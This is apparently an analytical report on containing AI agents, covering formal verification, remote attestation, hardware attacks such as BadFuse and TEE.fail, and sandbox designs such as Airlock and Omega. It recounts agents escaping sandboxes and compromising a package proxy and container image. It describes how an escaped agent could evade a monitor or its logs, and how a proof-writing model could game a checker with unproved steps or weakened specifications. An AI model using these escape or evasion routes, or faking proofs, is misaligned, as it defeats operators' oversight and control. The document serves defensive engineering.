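Since 2009, researchers and companies have proved properties of components closer to the ones that agent sandboxes use. In 2021, researchers at Columbia University presented SeKVM, which divides KVM into a small core and a large remainder that includes the rest of the Linux kernel. They proved that, on a multiprocessor Arm machine, the core keeps each virtual machine's data secret and unaltered even if the remainder is hostile.

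Researchers at Columbia and Arm followed in 2022 with a proof about an early version of the firmware behind Arm's confidential virtual machines (VMs), whose memory the hardware protects from the host. VeriSMo, published in 2024 by a team that included Microsoft researchers, is a verified module that runs inside confidential VMs on AMD processors and protects security services from the rest of the VM.

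SeKVM protects virtual machines from the host, but an operator who confines an agent mostly wants to protect the host from the agent's virtual machine. If an agent used a flaw like PwnEscape to take over the host's Linux kernel, SeKVM's proven guarantees would still cover the contents of other virtual machines, but not files on the host. For the proof to cover those files, the operator would have to keep them in another virtual machine and make sure that nothing outside SeKVM's core could decrypt or change them on the way there.

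Commercial use has begun. In December 2025, AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine for machines with its Graviton5 processors. AWS says this small component keeps customers' virtual machines apart and that its engineers have formally verified it. An agent on such a machine may benefit without its operator doing anything. But the engine only separates one rented machine from another, so it doesn't restrict what the agent does to the repository, keys and network connections that the operator has placed on the same machine. According to the seL4 Foundation, a company called Neutrality is building Atoll, a hosting platform based on seL4 that is supposed to come with a proof of isolation between customers.

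No widely used agent sandbox appears to have a fully verified kernel or hypervisor of its own. The closest is Firecracker, where AWS engineers have used an automatic tool, Kani, to prove properties of selected parts, such as the code that limits a guest's disk and network traffic. Those proofs don't rule out flaws elsewhere, such as the memory error that AWS found in one of Firecracker's virtual devices in April 2026.

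Research designs for agents mostly leave verification for later. Zhang proposes to verify PunkGo with Verus, the tool that VeriSMo's developers used for their Rust code. Zhao and colleagues correctly present seL4 as evidence that a kernel like the one AgenticOS needs can be formally verified, but seL4's theorems would not transfer to a different kernel. *Airlock* has a milder form of the same problem. It relies on Arm's firmware for confidential VMs but modifies that firmware so that two VMs can communicate directly. A proof about the original firmware would need to be extended to cover the changes, and the experience with seL4's reply permissions suggests that a small change can take a lot of work to verify.

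### AI-assisted proof

Cost is the main reason so little software has a proof, and language models may reduce it. They are better suited to writing proofs than to approving an agent's actions, because nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof. The model proposes the proof, and a small, deterministic program checks every step. If the model makes a mistake, the check fails. The seL4 team already divides the work this way between people and Isabelle, and the seL4 Foundation says that humans are good at creating proofs while computers are very good at checking them.

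*AutoVerus* (2024), a research system that uses language models to write proofs for Rust code, succeeded on more than 90 percent of 150 tasks. The tasks were small programs with the specification supplied, and models have improved a great deal since. Operating system kernels are harder to verify because their parts depend on one another. Klein, Heiser and colleagues had to prove more than 150 rules that are always true of seL4's data, which took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement step.

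An operator who accepts a machine-written proof must still check what it proves. Isabelle lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and continue as if it were proved. A model that could not find a proof might leave such a step in, add a convenient assumption, or weaken the specification until the code satisfied it. A script can detect unproved steps and new assumptions, but a person has to judge whether the specification still expresses the policy.

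Anthropic's experiments, as Help Net Security describes them, suggest that finding the right property is a large part of the difficulty. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs containing 21 known logic bugs in total and tried several methods of finding them. In one, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct and noted where the proof failed.

| Method | Bugs found from the code alone | Bugs found when told the rule that the code should obey |
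|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

Being told the rule also gave the models a strong hint about where to look, because the code was known to break each rule. The bugs came from only four projects, and some newer models recognized many of the older bugs from their training. No proof checker was involved, so these results measure skill at finding mistakes more than at proving their absence. Even so, the jump from 8 to 21 fits the example of the path checker, where the theorem was easy and the problem was the missing fact about links.

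The same tools help people look for flaws in the parts of a system that proofs don't cover. Version 17.0.0 of seL4 followed an audit of unverified configurations and code outside the proofs, and the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues. An attacker with a capable model could do a similar search, using the public list of assumptions to decide where to look.

### The value of a list of assumptions

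Proponents of verification regard that list as one of its main benefits. The seL4 Foundation argues that assumptions "are not limitations or problems", because stating them lets people decide whether to trust a system by examining a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. An operator's trust in a kernel is vague until a proof gives reviewers specific tasks, which here are to read some 340 lines of assembly and 1,200 lines of boot code and to test the handling of caches.

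The events of 2026 support this argument. Both flaws that affected verified versions of seL4 in July were in areas that its developers had already listed as assumptions, and the later audit focused on such code. Reviewers had no such list to direct them to the network code behind PwnEscape.

A short list of assumptions can still include large ones. "The hardware works correctly" takes one line but covers an entire processor, whose design few operators can inspect. There is also no guarantee that the list is complete. The kernel's own access to memory depends on conditions that the seL4 team worked out by hand, and the Foundation tells readers that they "have to trust us" to have found all of them. Omissions from the specification, like the links in the path example, would not be on the list.

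The list also covers only one component. In the earlier example of a coding agent in a microVM, the rule about installing packages depended on thirteen components, and a kernel like seL4 could replace at most two of them, the hypervisor and the host kernel. With the invented risk of 1 percent for each component, making both perfect would lower the upper limit on the total risk from 13 to 11 percent. The improvement would be larger if the host kernel is by far the riskiest of the thirteen, as it may well be. A verified kernel would have done nothing about the package proxy through which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta says that every component may behave exactly as proven while the system remains unpredictable.

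One response is to make the other components small enough to verify too. Most parts of LionsOS, the operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code, and Heiser reports that verifying such parts with automatic tools looks feasible from early attempts. The kernel lets each part affect the others only through defined interfaces, so engineers can verify the parts one at a time. A package proxy built this way would have to do far less than Artifactory, perhaps fetching a single kind of package from a fixed list of sources. Its specification would also have to include facts about the outside world, such as whether a request for a permitted package can carry a message to someone else.

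## What attestation proves about a running sandbox

A verified kernel or package proxy protects an operator only if the machine runs it. The operator of a rented server did not see it start and cannot rely on its software to confirm what is running, because compromised software can report anything. Remote attestation relies on the hardware instead: part of the processor signs a report of which software the machine loaded, and a remote verifier checks the report before trusting the machine with keys, data or an agent.

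*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) distinguishes three roles. The attester is the machine being examined, the verifier checks its report, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. An operator who rents servers for agents is the relying party and may also be the verifier.

### How a machine produces a report

A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The vendor builds a secret into the processor and issues a certificate for the signing key that the hardware derives from it. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
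2. As the machine starts, each stage measures the next one before handing over control. To measure a component is to compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the component does, and add it to a protected record.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
4. The hardware signs the record together with the challenge and the version of its own firmware.
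5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, then compares the record with the values it expects.

Without the challenge, a machine could save a good report and keep presenting it after someone replaced its kernel. The report also has to be tied to the connection. Otherwise an attacker can pass the challenge to an honest machine, forward that machine's report, and receive the secrets meant for that machine. Sakurai describes such attacks on protocols that tie the report to the connection too loosely. Stronger protocols include the server's certificate in the signed data, so the attacker also needs a private key from the honest machine.

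The verifier needs a source for its expected values. For AMD processors, a public tool called sev-snp-measure computes the measurement a given virtual machine should have at launch. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential VMs, lists the tool in its references.

### A three-stage example

The record has to cover several components in a fixed amount of space, so each stage folds the next component into it by this rule:

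new = H(old || hash of next component)

Here H is the hash function and || joins the two values end to end. The record starts at zero when the machine boots. Software can extend it but cannot set it to a value of its choice.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses three-digit ones. H is the remainder when the two numbers, written one after the other, are divided by 997. The firmware has hash 412, the kernel 087 and the sandbox program 655. The table shows the record with the original kernel, and again after someone has changed one byte of the kernel, which changes its hash to 530.

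| Stage | Component's hash | Record | Hash with the changed kernel | Record with the changed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 000 | none | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 087 | 326 | 530 | 769 |
| Sandbox program | 655 | 636 | 655 | 968 |

In the kernel row, for example, 412 and 087 join to make 412087, which leaves a remainder of 326. The final value is then 968, so a verifier that expects 636 refuses the machine. The sandbox program is the same in both cases, but the final value differs because it also depends on the kernel's hash.

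A hostile kernel cannot remove its own hash from the record, because the firmware added it before the kernel ran. The kernel can add further entries, and with the toy function that would be enough to hide it. Loading a component with hash 323 in place of the sandbox program would bring the record from 769 back to 636. A real function such as SHA-384 gives a 384-bit result, and nobody knows a practical way to find a component that would bring the record back to a chosen value.

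### Four separate claims

It is easy to read too much into a matching report. Suppose a verifier receives exactly the record it expected from a host that runs agent sandboxes. Four claims may seem to follow:

1. The machine loaded this code.
2. This code is correct.
3. This code is still uncompromised.
4. The policy it enforces is the intended one.

Attestation is evidence for the first claim, but only for the measured parts of the system. In 2025, Takekoshi and colleagues found that AMD's launch measurement left out some tables that the host passes to a confidential VM. A hostile host could use these tables to run its own code in the VM's kernel, according to the review of earlier attacks in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026). The attestation report would still have matched, because the measurement didn't cover the altered tables.

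The second claim needs other evidence. Any host with the PwnEscape flaw could have passed attestation during the 18 years before anyone found it, because a kernel's hash does not show whether the kernel is flawed. Once a flaw is public, an operator can remove the flawed version from the list of expected values. Attestation then lets the operator refuse every host that has not installed the fix, without relying on the hosting company's assurances.

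The third claim fails when an attacker takes over a program after it has started. OpenAI's package proxy presumably loaded the code that JFrog had shipped, and agents gained control of it while it was running. A new report would still have matched the expected measurement, because the program is measured when it loads. The challenge shows only that the hardware signed the report recently. The threat model for *Airlock*, a design that separates agents from the monitor that checks them, states that attestation does not prove measured software remains uncompromised.

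Attestation is better suited to another part of the same incident, in which OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted container image in the proxy's store. If a workload had started from that image, a measurement at launch would have differed from the expected value, provided that the agents could not also change that value.

For the fourth claim, a designer can measure the policy file along with the code. The report then shows which policy the machine loaded, but somebody still has to know that the hash belongs to a policy that matches the operator's intent. If a developer lists the wrong folder as writable, attestation confirms only that the machine loaded the policy containing that mistake. In Cowork's case, a measured configuration would have recorded that the whole disk was shared, but this would have raised an alarm only if the verifier had expected narrower access.

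### Tying a measurement to code that someone has checked

An operator cannot judge a program's quality from its hash alone, but reproducible builds connect the hash to source code. Two people who compile the same source can get slightly different files, because the tools insert the time or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so an outsider can compile the published source, compute the measurement and confirm that it equals the one in the report. A review of the source then applies to the running machine. The review may still have missed a flaw, and outsiders who all used the same altered compiler, as in Thompson's example, would all reproduce the same altered program.

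A public log addresses a different risk, that a vendor gives one customer a special version. Anyone can see what is added to the log, and nobody can remove entries unnoticed. If verifiers accept only measurements in the log, the vendor cannot deploy a special version without leaving a public record of it. This deters secret changes but does not prevent them, and it works only if somebody reads the log.

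The strongest evidence is a proof about the very binary that the machine measures, like the one for some configurations of seL4. Let b be the proved binary and m its measurement. The argument has three premises:

- The report shows that H(loaded code) = m.
- Anyone can compute that H(b) = m.
- The proof shows that b meets its specification.

If nobody can find two different programs with the same hash, the loaded code is b and therefore meets its specification. This conclusion requires both the proof that the file b meets the specification and the report of the hash of the code loaded on the machine.

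Combining attestation with a proof like seL4's also helps with the third claim. Attestation establishes the kernel's starting state and the proof covers every step after it, so a verifier has good reason to believe that the kernel is still uncompromised hours after the measurement. With an ordinary kernel, the verifier has no such reason, because an attacker may have compromised it since the measurement.

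Attestation does not remove the proof's assumptions or any gaps in its specification, and it depends on the processor both to run the code correctly and to report on it accurately. A single hardware flaw could therefore invalidate the proof's assumptions and falsify the report, which makes it another common-cause failure. If the same team or company also controls the source, the build and the expected values, the verifier is relying on one party for all three.

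### An attested identity for an agent

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, published in December 2025 by researchers in Munich and Lisbon, applies attestation to agents in a system called Omega. A cloud agent depends on a model from one company, instructions from another and tools from a third. An ordinary attestation report describes a virtual machine as a single block, but Omega's report lists these parts separately.

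Many agents share one confidential VM, which is connected to a confidential graphics processor that protects the model held in the processor's memory. AMD's hardware divides the VM into three privilege levels. A small monitor runs at the highest level, and a platform layer and an orchestrator run at the middle level. The orchestrator starts agents, checks their requests against a policy and keeps a log. The agents run at the lowest level and have no network or storage of their own.

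The hardware measures the monitor, and measurements of everything else follow in stages, so that Omega need not repeat the slow ones for every request:

| Part of the identity | When Omega measures it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor, platform layer, orchestrator and graphics processor | Once per platform | 8.3 s |
| Language model | At an application's first use | 15.6 s |
| Agent | At an application's first use | 1.6 s |
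| User's input and the result | With every request | about 0.2 s |

The identity also includes any add-on weights that adapt the model, the agent provider's policy and the user's policy. Attestation takes about 26 seconds for the first request if nothing is cached, and about a fifth of a second for later ones. The user gets a report that ties the result to the request, the policy and the software that produced it.

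This protects a user against a cloud provider who reads memory or swaps the software, and against one agent spying on another. It also exposes the substitution of a different model. The paper lists model attestation as its defence against backdoored models as well. This works if someone substitutes an altered model for the intended one, but if the intended model already contained a backdoor when its maker released it, the measurement would still match. This kind of limit is explicit in the threat model, which assumes that a component behaves as measured once Omega has validated it and does not cover the component's later compromise. The threat model therefore assumes the second and third claims.

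The trusted base consists of AMD's and NVIDIA's hardware and Omega's runtime. Omega excludes the host's operating system from this base, but the prototype's platform layer is built on Linux and its orchestrator is written in Python, so the base still includes a Linux kernel and a Python interpreter. An agent trying to escape would attack that layer, much as an agent in a container would attack the host's kernel.

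The team analyzed the attestation protocol with Tamarin, a tool that models an attacker who can read, change and drop any network message. They proved that if a user accepts a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result, and the attacker knows neither the request nor the result. The proof took about 200 seconds to compute. It covers the messages but not the code that sends them, and it assumes that the hardware's own reports are sound.

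Each turn of an agent's work took 5 to 20 percent less time than with a separate confidential VM per agent, but on average 36 percent more than with ordinary containers. These figures exclude the time spent computing measurements. They also come from a prototype that did not yet include the isolation between privilege levels and ran without trusted boot, the procedure that measures the platform as it starts. From a small benchmark, the team estimates that the missing isolation would add at most 0.03 percent. That estimate may be accurate, but nobody has tested whether the finished isolation would withstand a hostile agent.

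The policy checks did run, and in five kinds of attack on an agent, between 90 and 100 percent of attempts succeeded without a policy and none succeeded with one. For one kind, an altered money transfer, stopping the attack depends on the user noticing the change and refusing it. The team also wrote the policies with these attacks in mind, so the result shows that enforcement works when the policy fits the threat, which is the fourth claim.

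### Attacks on the hardware root

Everything so far depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys or found other ways to obtain false reports. These attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a section of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine. Omega uses SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Access needed | Guarantee lost | Vendor's reply |
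|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | Running software on the machine | Secrecy of SGX memory; the attestation key | Intel said its next processors would not be affected |
| BadRAM, 2024 | Physical access, or in some cases control of the kernel or of firmware updates | Integrity of SEV-SNP guests; truthful reports | AMD issued firmware updates |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Protection of SGX and SEV-SNP memory | Both vendors: out of scope |
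| WireTap, 2025 | Physical access, or tampering before delivery | The SGX attestation key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access | SGX and TDX attestation keys; secrets inside SEV-SNP guests | Both vendors: out of scope |
| BadFuse, 2026 | Control of the host and its stored firmware, with no physical access | The root secret behind SEV-SNP reports on one processor generation | AMD: no action necessary |

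In *Foreshadow*, Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues used extracted keys to forge reports that other computers accepted as genuine. SGX hid which machine had signed a report to protect users' privacy, so a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in all SGX machines, the researchers warn on the Foreshadow website. Trend Micro's *Foreshadow/L1TF Intel Processor Vulnerabilities* is the source for Intel's promise about its next processors.

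The BadRAM attack needed less than $10 of equipment, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. The researchers who discovered it faked attestation reports and put backdoors into protected virtual machines. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rated the flaw as medium, with a score of 5.3 out of 10, because an attacker must already have so much access. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers confirmed AMD's updates resolved the flaw.

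In 2025 much of the same team presented Battering RAM, an attack that cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers despite the earlier updates. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where the work began, says that an attacker might get access through data-centre maintenance staff or state surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace. AMD states in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it will not release a mitigation, because SEV-SNP's published threat model excludes such attacks. Intel gave a similar answer and declined to issue a CVE number, but it recommended an integrity setting on newer processors for additional protection.

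The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks targeted the signing keys. The WireTap researchers told SecurityWeek that they took an SGX key from a machine "in fully trusted status". The attacker must have access to the hardware, in person or in the supply chain, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. TEE.fail extended the work to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000, and say that hobbyists could build it from second-hand parts.

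Chuang and colleagues could use an Intel key to sign a report for software that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an unprotected graphics processor, by presenting another computer's report as their own. On AMD's newest servers, they took secrets from inside a confidential VM. This is serious for the secrets' owner but does not by itself forge a report. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), both repeat that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has also told the researchers that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors.

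### A software attack from 2026

Shen and Qin's attack, BadFuse, needs no physical access, so that defence does not apply. It targets the part of AMD's design that is supposed to prevent false reports about old firmware. Without that protection, a host could install an outdated version with a known flaw, take control of it, and use it to sign a report that lists the version as current.

AMD's answer was to give each firmware version its own secret, derived from a root secret in the chip. In simplified form, the secret for the highest version, K₂₅₅, is the root itself, and each older version gets the hash of the one above it:

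Kᵥ₋₁ = H(Kᵥ)

An attacker who takes over version 5 learns K₅ and can compute K₄, but cannot compute K₆, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. The verifier can therefore believe a report signed with the key for version 6. This depends on the root staying hidden, because anyone who has it can compute the secret for every version.

Shen and Qin extracted the root from a processor of the EPYC Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They first took over old firmware through a weakness that AMD had mentioned in 2021, then used a second weakness to reach the root. AMD published a notice about the first step. The company's expert replied about the second that he "doesn't believe any action is necessary", since the attack depends on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

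That reply misses the purpose of versioned secrets, which is to keep reports truthful even after someone has exploited old firmware. SEV-SNP's threat model also includes the attacker, a hostile host that controls the stored firmware. The result covers only Milan, and Shen and Qin do not claim that later generations have the same weakness. On Milan, though, a report no longer shows which firmware is running if the verifier has reason to distrust the host.

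Shen and Qin mention two other software attacks from 2026. Fabricked bypasses SEV-SNP's protections by interfering with how the machine starts up, and StackWarp can corrupt data inside a protected guest. AMD has issued updates for StackWarp.

### Whether physical attacks can be out of scope

AMD and Intel had excluded physical attacks in their documents before these results appeared. How much the exclusion matters to an operator depends on who has physical possession of the machine.

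Attacks that require physical access matter little to an operator who keeps the server in a locked room and worries only about the agent, since the agent has no such access. BadFuse is a greater concern, because an agent that had taken over the host and could rewrite its stored firmware would have all the access the attack requires.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes confidential computing as separating the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If physical attacks are out of scope, this separation is only partial for a rented server, because the customer still has to trust the hosting company's staff with the hardware. The protection is still worth having, because someone would have to physically open the server to steal its data, whereas an administrator of an ordinary cloud machine could steal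 it remotely.

With this exclusion, attestation proves almost nothing when the verifier distrusts the machine's owner. Chuang and colleagues found this in blockchain networks that let anybody join with a machine that passes attestation. The same would be true if an AI company used attestation to convince a regulator or a customer that its agents ran in a particular sandbox on servers in its own building. The company would possess the machines and have a motive to misreport.

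Carefully guarding the operator's machines cannot rule out forged reports, because an attacker can extract a key from a machine elsewhere and use it to sign a convincing report about a server that does not exist. As an invented example, suppose a verifier accepts any of 10,000 genuine machines, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance that its holder has extracted its key. The chance that at least one key is available for forging reports is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

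Sakurai's remedy is to establish which organization manages the machine. Each processor has a unique identifier. The organization signs the identifiers of the machines it guards, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the report is one of those. A report signed with a key from the garage carries an identifier the organization hasn't signed, so the verifier rejects it. In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines.

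Similar schemes include Intel's proposed ownership endorsements for its own processors and a special signing key that AMD offers cloud providers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared registry of where machines are, with physical witnesses and a majority vote for each new entry. All of these schemes put the organization that guards the hardware back into the trusted base. Intel acknowledges this by advising relying parties to "understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

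Knowing the location does not help against software attacks from the host. Sakurai assumes that a hardware flaw is either known, in which case a verifier can detect it from the firmware version in the report, or unknown, in which case no check would help. BadFuse fits neither case because it is publicly known but cannot be detected from the report. An organization that manages Milan servers would have to keep its own administrators, and any agent that escaped onto the host, away from the stored firmware.

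### Two opposite adversaries

Like SeKVM, confidential computing was designed to protect an honest workload from a hostile host. A sandbox has to protect the host from a hostile workload, and blocking the host's access to the guest's memory does not stop the guest from escaping.

Moving an agent from an ordinary virtual machine to a confidential one therefore does little to contain it. The host still handles the guest's devices and packets, so the agent might still be able to exploit a flaw like PwnEscape. The move can even make containment harder, because it stops even an honest provider from inspecting the guest's memory for signs of an attack.

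An agent that escapes its sandbox and takes over the host's kernel becomes a hostile host, the adversary that confidential computing was built to resist. If the monitor that enforces the policy runs behind the hardware's protection, the agent still cannot read the monitor's credentials or rewrite its rules. The same boundary protects the monitor from the agent before and after the escape.

This works only under three conditions. The monitor must be separate from the agent, because putting both behind one boundary protects them from the host but not from each other. The agent must have no other way to reach files or the network. And whoever supplies the credentials must check the monitor's attestation, including its policy, before handing them over. Otherwise a compromised host could start a fake monitor and collect the credentials.

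Omega meets the first condition in principle by placing its monitor, platform layer and agents at different privilege levels of one VM, while Airlock gives the monitor a separate confidential VM. Neither design can force a hostile host to keep the monitor running, so the agent's requests must fail when the monitor does not respond. Neither would have protected all the secrets that OpenAI's agents read as cluster administrators in July, because a credential store that gives secrets to administrators would still do so inside a confidential VM.

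## Prototypes that expect part of the enforcement stack to fall

Most sandbox designs offer no protection once an agent has taken over the host's kernel. *Airlock*, a prototype that researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft described in November 2026, is supposed to keep enforcing the policy even then. Its threat model assumes the agent can run any code in its own virtual machine, including in the kernel. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be hostile and cooperate with the agent. The design relies instead on the processor, its firmware and a second confidential VM.

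### Three places for the supervisor

Airlock adapts OpenShell, the open-source runtime for agents that NVIDIA (2026) presents as the software half of its agent safety platform. OpenShell gives each agent a supervisor, a program that checks the agent's connections against the policy, adds credentials to approved requests and opens the real connections itself. An agent that takes over the supervisor can ignore the policy, so it matters where the supervisor runs. *Airlock* compares three arrangements:

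- The supervisor is outside the agent's sandbox but relies on the host's software to keep the agent away from it. If the host falls, so does the supervisor.
- The agent and the supervisor share one confidential VM. The hardware protects both from the host, but an agent that takes over the VM's kernel also controls the supervisor.
- The supervisor has a confidential VM of its own, the Airlock VM. Taking over the agent's VM or the host does not give an attacker control of it.

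Airlock uses the third arrangement. On AMD processors, this design needs firmware changes that only the manufacturer can make, so the team suggests separating the supervisor by privilege level instead, much as *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* does.

### Files, connections and keys

The agent's VM has no network card or disk that it can use by itself. It has one virtual device for connections and another for files, and the Airlock VM serves both. The processor's firmware gives the two VMs a region of memory that nothing else can access, and stops the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host. The firmware does not allow these rules to change once they are in force, so an agent that controls its own kernel cannot use shared memory to open a third route.

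When the agent asks for a connection, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request, then connects through the Airlock VM's own network interface. A compromised kernel can forge requests, but they must pass the same check.

The Airlock VM looks up each file path inside one exported directory and does not follow symbolic links out of it. This prevents the link attack on the path checker in the earlier example. Hard links cannot lead out of the directory either, because the prototype keeps the agent's files on their own disk partition and hard links cannot cross partitions.

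The paper says the file policy remains effective even if the agent controls its whole VM, but this may be only partly true. The rules depend on which user is making a request, and the Airlock VM gets this information from the agent's kernel. The operator's policy applies to the sandbox's user, while root in the agent's VM is subject only to rules that come with Airlock. As the paper describes it, an agent that controlled the kernel could label its requests as root's and avoid the operator's policy. Lampson and colleagues identified this problem, in which a monitor cannot reliably determine who sent a request. An operator could limit the damage by exporting only files that the agent is allowed to use.

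Real passwords and access keys stay in the Airlock VM. The agent receives fake ones, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in requests to approved servers, so an agent that reached the network another way would not have the user's keys. A server might still include a real key in its reply. *Tracekit Box*, which uses the same method, removes keys from any reply that its proxy can read.

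The agent can still use a hidden key for anything the approved server allows. Airlock's guarantees exclude misuse of authorized services, so they would not cover the upload through Anthropic's API in the Cowork case or an attack like the one on OpenAI's package proxy.

### A log that the attacker cannot rewrite

A logging program in the Airlock VM records the policies in force, the decisions about files, and the connections the agent opens. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, which exposes any later change to a record. An attacker who controlled the logger could still rewrite the whole chain, so Airlock also sends the records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.

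A new HTTPS connection must wait until its record has reached this outside ledger. The logger sends records of file accesses in batches, every two seconds by default, and the agent does not wait for them. If nothing happens, the logger sends an entry every ten seconds so an investigator can distinguish an idle agent from a stopped logger.

If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the entries already in the ledger survive, but the last few seconds of file records may be lost. An attack through the file device would fall in that interval, so the lost records could be the most useful ones. Each entry holds at most 8 KiB, and when a batch is larger, the ledger keeps only a hash and a count of the records that do not fit. An agent could try to exploit this by making many requests at once.

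The log covers only what crosses the boundary of the agent's VM, so METR could not have used it to determine whether agents' transcripts showed the commands that had really run.

| What the attacker controls | What survives | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's VM, including its kernel | Network policy, secrecy of keys, Airlock's built-in file rules, the log | Possibly the operator's own file rules |
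| The host as well | The same | Assurance that the system keeps running; some protection against leaks through timing |
| The Airlock VM | Entries already in the outside ledger | The policy, the keys and the reliability of later entries |
| The firmware or processor | Nothing that the design guarantees | All the protections above |

### What the prototype showed

Processors with Arm's confidential VMs were not yet on sale when the team built Airlock, so they used an emulator to check that the design worked and measured its speed on a Radxa development board that imitates the missing hardware in software. They compared Airlock with ordinary OpenShell in a single confidential VM. An agent program called OpenClaw, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, performed 12 tasks six times in each configuration.

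| Measure | OpenShell in one VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 7% longer |
| Local system time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | 33% longer |
| Time per task with the outside ledger | 85.7 s | 95.0 s | 11% longer |
| Socket throughput | | | 51–70% lower |
| Small file writes forced to disk | | | 35% lower throughput |

The total time rose much less than the local system time because the agent spent over 70 percent of each task waiting for the model. The 7 percent figure is rough because the agent did not take the same steps every time. Disk-heavy tasks ran 4 percent faster with Airlock, but the agent happened to take fewer steps in those runs. Despite the large loss of socket throughput, the slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, which is faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card.

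These measurements did not include protection for the stored data, which a hostile host could otherwise read or replace with an older copy. When the team added that protection, large reads slowed from 112 to 14 megabytes per second, with and without Airlock. The team attributes the slowdown to the board, which has to do the encryption in software, and expects a much smaller loss on production hardware.

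The paper reports no trial in which an agent tries to escape. The board could not have supported a complete trial, because it lacks the hardware checks that are meant to protect a confidential VM's memory from the host. The case for Airlock's security therefore rests on reasoning about its design. That reasoning excludes physical attacks and assumes that the hardware and firmware lack the kinds of flaws researchers have repeatedly found in AMD's and Intel's equivalents.

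### Moving trust instead of reducing it

*Airlock* asks whether hardware-backed isolation can have "a small trusted computing base", but its prototype does not have one. The Airlock VM runs a full Linux kernel, OpenShell's supervisor and control programs, a file server and the logger. Its kernel replaces the host's Linux kernel in the trusted base for the network policy.

The team added about 12,600 lines of code, of which at least 9,500 run in the firmware or the Airlock VM and must be trusted. This trusted code is roughly the size of the whole seL4 kernel but, unlike seL4, has no formal proof of correctness.

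Airlock moves trust more than it reduces it, but this can still improve security if the newly trusted components are harder to attack. An agent cannot run programs on the Airlock VM's kernel, so it could not exploit a flaw like GhostLock there. It should also be unable to exploit a flaw like PwnEscape, because the agent's VM has no network card to send the packets that triggered that flaw.

The interface between the VMs is narrow, but by default Airlock handles the agent's socket traffic with code in the Airlock VM's trusted kernel, because that was faster on the board. An attacker who found a flaw in that code could take over the kernel in one step. Airlock can also handle the traffic in an ordinary program, where a flaw would do less damage at first.

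Enforcement can also run on a separate processor. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, the hardware-based half of its platform, which runs on a BlueField-4 processor between a server and the model its agents use. Sentry decrypts the agents' traffic, checks it against the policy, and inspects the memory in which the agents run. An agent that took over the whole server would not automatically control Sentry, which NVIDIA calls "trusted even when host resources can't be trusted".

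Sentry also adds components to the trusted base. Its gateway is built on Envoy, a general-purpose open-source proxy, and decrypts the traffic, so an attacker who took it over could read everything passing through. Sentry also needs supported hardware (Help Net Security, *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*, 2026). The claims about Sentry's protection come from NVIDIA, which sells that hardware.

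### Designs that still rely on the host

*SideKernel*, the microVM sandbox for Macs, expects less of the enforcement stack to fail. Its developer, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, relies on macOS and the virtual machine software to remain secure. A small proxy on the Mac adds the agent's credentials to its requests, so the microVM does not normally contain those credentials.

Several of SideKernel's features trade protection for convenience. It shares the current folder with the agent, which can change or delete anything in it, and automatically makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac. A switch blocks outside connections except those to Anthropic's API, the route that the Cowork upload used. SideKernel does not yet keep logs, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

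The developer also says he now develops SideKernel inside SideKernel. With the project folder shared, an agent working there could edit the source code of its own future sandbox. The next version's security would then depend on the developer noticing the change before building it.

These compromises exist because a sandbox protects only people who use it. In the developer's informal survey of 68 coding agent users, 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox and 35 had never done so. Many respondents worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among ordinary users. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests of features such as file sharing and saved settings, the same number as Docker Sandboxes. None of the tests involved an attempt to escape.

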